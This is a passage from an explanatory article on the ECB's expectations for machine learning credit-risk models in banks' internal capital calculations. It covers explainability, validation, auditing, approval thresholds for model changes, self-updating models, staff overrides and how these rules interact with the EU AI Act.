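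To address these problems, the ECB says banks should know the state of the art, set criteria for evaluating their tools and document the tools' weaknesses. It treats the documentation as a legal duty under Article 175 of the Regulation and expects validators to review the tools every year. This is sensible, but documenting a weakness doesn't remove it, and the ECB doesn't say how stable an explanation has to be to count as "robust". A bank could therefore describe its tool's instability accurately and still not know whether the tool is acceptable.

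Even imperfect explanations can expose serious mistakes. For example, an explanation of a model trained on the pandemic years might show that a 50% fall in revenue adds only 0.2 points to a restaurant's probability of default. An experienced lender would see at once that the model is wrong, even though the explanation describes it correctly.

### Do the requirements keep useful models out?

Banks complained about uncertainty well before the ECB wrote its section. In its February 2022 response, AFME said developing machine learning models was very challenging because the "goalpost or acceptance-threshold is unknown". Its members said they made limited use of machine learning in internal models mainly because it was difficult to show that they complied with the rules. They said explanation techniques already worked well in fraud prevention, and asked regulators to state how much explainability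 would be enough and which techniques would be acceptable.

The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) objected that machine learning algorithms and their data are not inherently more complex than traditional methods, and that how complex they are depends on the application. The ECB accepts part of this by asking for proportionate treatment, but it still counts machine learning as a source of complexity.

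The EBA reported in 2023 that most banks still used regression in their internal models and attributed this partly to doubts about whether machine learning could meet the requirements. The ECB's section now answers some of AFME's questions by describing what explanations should show and labelling some recommendations as best practice, but it names no accepted techniques and sets no threshold. A fixed list of techniques would soon become outdated, and banks might choose a tool because it is on the list, even if it suits their model badly.

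It is unclear whether the section has led more banks to use machine learning. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, from October 2026, still calls logistic regression the industry standard and "easy to justify to regulators", but cites a 2015 study for this.

The ECB makes its demands mainly so that people can exercise informed judgement over the model's output. Columba and colleagues, who have no capital to save by using machine learning, reached a similar view. Machine learning ranked firms better than the Bank of Italy's traditional model, but they concluded that it is too hard to interpret to replace that model fully. They recommend using the two together, with tools that show analysts why they disagree.

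However, keeping a simpler model isn't necessarily safer. In the Spanish data, Lasso overestimated defaults in some groups and underestimated them in others by larger margins than XGBoost did. A bank that keeps such a model may hold more capital in total and still charge its riskiest borrowers too little.

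## How are these models checked, changed and used in credit decisions?

A bank may use an approved model for years, while its borrowers, its data and the economy change. The ECB therefore also sets expectations for who checks a machine learning model, which changes need new approval and how the model may influence lending.

### How complexity raises the level of scrutiny

The ECB expects a bank to regularly assess the complexity of each internal model and label those that are highly complex or dynamic. A dynamic model adapts or recalibrates itself in response to new inputs. Complexity depends mainly on the mathematics, the data, and how central and automated the machine learning component is. A neural network that assigns ratings is therefore more complex than one that only helps staff find errors in the data.

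Complexity is one criterion for deciding whether a model is material, alongside the amount and riskiness of the loans it covers. Validators must carry out the main yearly tests of material models themselves, but for other models they can also draw on tests by the unit that maintains the model. Material models also need a full validation at least every three years, and senior managers should see a comparison of PDs with actual default rates more than once a year. The ECB adds that machine learning models may need more frequent checks.

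### What validators and auditors test

Validators must be independent of the developers. In a large bank, the two groups should work in separate units that report to different senior managers, while a small bank may keep them in one unit with separate staff. The ECB says extensive use of machine learning may call for stricter separation.

The validators first ask whether the model needs to be so complex. They also test how much its results depend on the developers' choice of hyperparameters and on chance. They could, for example, retrain a model 50 times with different random seeds. If a firm gets a PD of 1% in most runs and 3% in the others, the capital required for its loan depends partly on the seed.

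Validators should pay particular attention to out-of-sample and out-of-time data. Suppose a bank trains a mortgage model on 80% of its borrowers from 2015 to 2021. The remaining 20% provide an out-of-sample test, which can reveal overfitting. Borrowers from 2023 provide an out-of-time test, which can also reveal that old patterns no longer hold. But if 2023 was another calm year, neither test shows how the model would perform in a recession.

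The ECB expects validators to use explainability techniques to find out where and why a model fails, in addition to the yearly review of those techniques. Banks set their own thresholds for the main tests and must investigate when a result breaches one. Internal audit provides a further check, partly because a bank could set a lenient threshold.

Internal auditors must review a bank's rating systems every year, though not every part in equal depth. They first assess the risks, then investigate high-risk areas thoroughly and the rest at least every three years. The ECB expects them generally to treat highly complex or dynamic machine learning models as high-risk, and recommends extra audits if something unexpected happens. Auditors also judge whether the validators are independent and do their work properly.

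The ECB expects sufficient skills in these techniques from developers, validators and auditors, as well as from the model's users, senior managers, the management body and the risk committee. Expertise at the parent bank isn't enough if a subsidiary calculates its own capital requirement. The law requires only a general understanding from the management body and a good one from senior managers. The ECB considers it best practice for meeting minutes to show that members debated and challenged the models.

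### Traceable IT and outside suppliers

No one can check a model's decision unless the bank can reconstruct what the model did. If a firm's rating fell in March and the bank installed a new version of the model in June, an auditor checking the downgrade needs the March version, its settings and the data it received. The ECB calls it best practice to have IT systems that track model versions and record every step and choice, so that the bank can replicate the model's decisions.

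This is harder when another company built the model. A bank may outsource the development and even some validation, but it remains responsible for both. The ECB expects the contract to give supervisors full and timely access to the information they need, including how the supplier developed the model. It also advises banks to get enough information to validate the model on their own portfolio. A supplier that treats its algorithm as a trade secret would therefore be a poor choice for an internal model.

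The bank also needs enough knowledge in-house to take over an outsourced task in an emergency, and a plan in case the supplier stops maintaining the model. A consultancy that helped build a model shouldn't validate models at the same bank until a cooling-off period has passed. The ECB applies the same expectations when one company in a banking group works for another.

### When does a changed model need new approval?

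EU law classifies model changes partly by how much they reduce risk-weighted assets, using thresholds in Delegated Regulation 529/2014. In March 2026, the EBA proposed a revision that keeps the same percentages. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) contains the draft, which needs the European Commission's endorsement. (RTS are regulatory technical standards, detailed rules that supplement a law.) The ECB's June 2026 guide still refers to the existing regulation.

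| What the bank must do | Cut in risk-weighted assets for the loans the model covers | Other example from the EBA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain approval | 15% or more | Switching from a simple regression to a random forest |
| Notify the supervisor two months ahead | 5% to less than 15% | Changing how staff may override ratings |
| Notify the supervisor afterwards | Less than 5% | Making a validation test stricter |

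A change also needs approval if it cuts the banking group's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 1.5% or more. The two months' notice gives supervisors time to challenge the bank's classification or the change itself.

Some model changes need approval whatever their effect on capital. The ECB generally expects banks to seek approval for the first switch from a largely traditional design to one based mostly on machine learning. A draft EBA rule would write a similar requirement into law. It sorts models into simple linear, simple non-linear and more complex ones, such as random forests or neural networks, and would require approval for any switch between these groups. A bank that replaced a random forest with a neural network would stay within the complex group, so it would need approval only if the change met another criterion.

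One such criterion is a major change in how the model ranks borrowers or distributes them across grades. This matters because the percentages count only reductions, and an update that lowers the capital for half of a portfolio and raises it equally for the other half leaves the total unchanged. But the ECB and the EBA both let the bank decide how large a change in ranking must be to count as significant, so a bank has some influence over which of its changes need approval. The EBA's draft limits this influence by requiring validators to assess the classification and banks to choose the stricter category when in doubt.

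The EBA wants fewer model changes to need approval. It found that the number of applications delayed improvements to models and left supervisors too little time to investigate problems on their own initiative. Under the draft, adding or removing a risk driver would need approval only if it significantly altered the ranking or distribution of borrowers, or crossed a percentage threshold. That would make it easier to correct a machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, but more would depend on how the bank itself defines "significant".

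### Models that update themselves

A dynamic model could change every month without anyone deciding to change it. The ECB does not forbid such models, but it expects a bank to justify using one and to monitor how the updates affect its results. The bank should also check whether an update could change the model's logic in an undesirable way. Machado said in his February 2026 speech that models which evolve with their data are harder to validate, and that banks need clear procedures for when one behaves unexpectedly.

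The bank must distinguish such updates from drift, which is a change in the model's performance that can occur even when the model itself stays the same. For example, if a bank starts lending through a website and attracts riskier customers, its model may become less accurate because the new customers differ from those in its training data.

Small updates are a problem for the approval system because together they can have a large effect. Suppose a model recalibrates itself every month, and each update lowers its portfolio's risk-weighted assets by 2%. No single update reaches even the 5% threshold. But after ten updates, the risk-weighted assets are 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of what they were, so a capital requirement of €20 million has dropped to about €16.3 million. The third update takes the total cut past 5%, and the ninth past 15%.

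Approval might be needed even earlier. If the portfolio accounts for 30% of the group's risk-weighted assets for credit risk, the first three updates together cut the group's total by almost 1.8%, above the 1.5% threshold.

The law forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. The ECB therefore expects banks with dynamic models to detect when a series of automatic changes becomes material. Banks should also prevent an update from taking effect automatically if it needs approval or advance notice. In the example, the model could still calculate its third update, but the bank would have to notify the supervisor and wait two months before using it.

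The ECB does not say over what period a bank should add up the updates. The safest method is to compare each new version with the last one the ECB approved. If a bank restarted its count every January, it could make seven such updates a year, a total cut of about 13%, and never reach 15%. The EBA's draft would treat changes of the same nature as one. It would let a bank split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but only under a phased plan already sent to the supervisor, which would be hard to write for updates the bank can't predict.

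These precautions remove much of the speed that makes a self-updating model attractive. Such models also seem to be rare, since none of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops let a credit-scoring model keep learning after deployment.

### Why an approved model must also influence lending

Under the use test in the Capital Requirements Regulation, the ratings and loss estimates that determine a bank's capital requirements must also play an essential role in its credit approval, risk management and decision-making. A bank applying to use the IRB approach for the first time must already have used ratings that broadly met the regulation's requirements in this way for at least three years.

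The use test gives banks a reason to estimate accurately. A bank would benefit from a low PD if it affected only the capital requirement, but when the same PD also helps determine who gets a loan, an estimate that is too low leads the bank to lend to people who don't repay. The ECB adds that loan officers who work with a model can report its mistakes to the developers.

A bank may use different numbers in different areas if it justifies the difference. For instance, it may remove a legal minimum from a PD or estimate the risk over a different period. If it leaves all or part of a machine learning model out of an area such as credit approval, the ECB expects it to document good reasons. A bank might explain that the model needs two years of account history, which new customers don't have. If the reason is that loan officers distrust the model's PDs, the supervisor would want to know why those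 PDs are good enough to calculate capital.

Altering the model for lending creates further risks. The ECB's examples of such changes are updating it more often and adding variables from customers' social media activity and online behaviour. These variables can lead to discrimination. For example, the websites a person visits may indicate their religion or ethnic origin, even if the bank never asks about either. The lending version may also become so different from the approved one that the bank can no longer learn much from it about the model that determines capital.

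Banks may also use a model in their internal assessment of how much capital they need. The ECB expects the model's results in stress tests to be explainable, plausible and not overly optimistic. This matters for models built from decision trees, which don't extrapolate beyond their training data.

### When staff overrule the model

An override is a change that a person makes to a model's input or output for a particular borrower. Suppose a firm reports a large loss because a flood destroyed its warehouse, but its insurer will cover the damage. An analyst who adjusts the profit figure before the model calculates the rating makes an input override. Lowering the finished rating by two grades because the firm's biggest customer has gone bankrupt would be an output override.

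The ECB expects banks to override a model only in exceptional cases, based on relevant information that the model doesn't capture well. Banks should limit the number and size of overrides and be stricter with those that improve a rating than with those that worsen it. Overrides are less common for retail loans, where banks process standardised information.

The ECB expects bank staff to consult explainability tools before they override a machine learning model, so that they understand what drove its result. It also advises them to record which tools they used. If the model has very many inputs, they should also describe the information it missed. Otherwise an analyst might lower a rating because of late payments the model has already counted.

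The bank should then compare the ratings before and after the overrides with the borrowers' actual defaults. If the overrides made the ratings worse at predicting defaults, the bank should tighten its rules. But if analysts override 150 of 1,000 ratings and 120 of those borrowers are builders, the model probably lacks a risk driver that matters in construction.

The ECB treats excessive overrides of a machine learning model's ratings as a strong sign that something may be wrong with its design, especially its complexity. Either staff have information the model lacks, or they don't understand the model well enough to trust it. The inference is reasonable, but it could discourage useful corrections, because a manager who knows that many overrides will raise doubts about an expensive model has a reason to ask for fewer. A low number doesn't prove that the model is good either, since staff may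 accept its ratings because they find them too hard to question.

### Lending models outside the guide and the AI Act

The machine learning section covers only capital models. If a bank uses the standardised approach for its consumer loans, the section does not apply to a neural network that approves or rejects applicants for those loans. The ECB still expects the bank to manage the risks of all its models, including this one. Data protection and consumer credit law also apply, and so may the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter duties for riskier AI systems.

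The Act's high-risk class includes AI systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" or to give them a credit score, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Natural persons are individuals, so a model that rates only companies falls outside this category. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm William Fry, the draft counts credit-scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, whether the lender runs its own model or gets one from another company.

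An internal model can also fall into this class because of the use test, which requires its ratings to play an essential part in approving new loans. In a footnote to the guide, the ECB says that the AI Act could affect internal models through this link between capital models and creditworthiness assessments. A model that only calculated capital for existing mortgages might not assess creditworthiness in the Act's sense, but the use test means that a bank can't easily escape the Act by declaring that its mortgage model is only for capital. The guide's exclusion of logistic regression doesn't determine whether the Act covers such a model, because the Act has its own definition of an AI system.

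An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The delay doesn't affect the ECB's expectations, which already apply.

### Do banks face double regulation?

Banks must already document, validate and monitor their internal models, so they have reason to fear that the AI Act will duplicate this work. DLA Piper says a key challenge for the sector is fitting the Act onto the strict rules that already govern banks' models.

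Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. The EBA published the results on 21 November 2025, and the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance four days later. Both institutions called for proportionate implementation without unnecessary burdens.

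The absence of contradictions only partly answers the complaint, since two laws can be compatible and still require duplicate work. Hogan Lovells points out in *AI regulation in financial services* that a bank which satisfies its prudential supervisor doesn't automatically comply with the AI Act. The EBA itself noted that the Act makes allowances for existing financial rules in some areas but not in others, such as human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity. Banking law already has extensive requirements in these areas.

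Complying with one law should not count as complying with the other, because capital rules protect a bank's depositors and creditors, while the AI Act's credit-scoring rules protect loan applicants. A model that predicts defaults accurately could satisfy a capital supervisor, but it should not be in use if it discriminates against an ethnic group. The same is true of a model that sets every PD too low, even if it treats all groups alike and could satisfy an authority concerned with discrimination.

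This justifies separate tests, but banks should not have to document the same facts twice. For example, a bank's record of where its training data came from could serve both authorities. The ECB can influence how the two sets of rules fit together because it contributes to the work on financial services under the AI Board, which brings together the member states. Machado said the ECB would stay involved in discussions on implementing and reviewing the Act.
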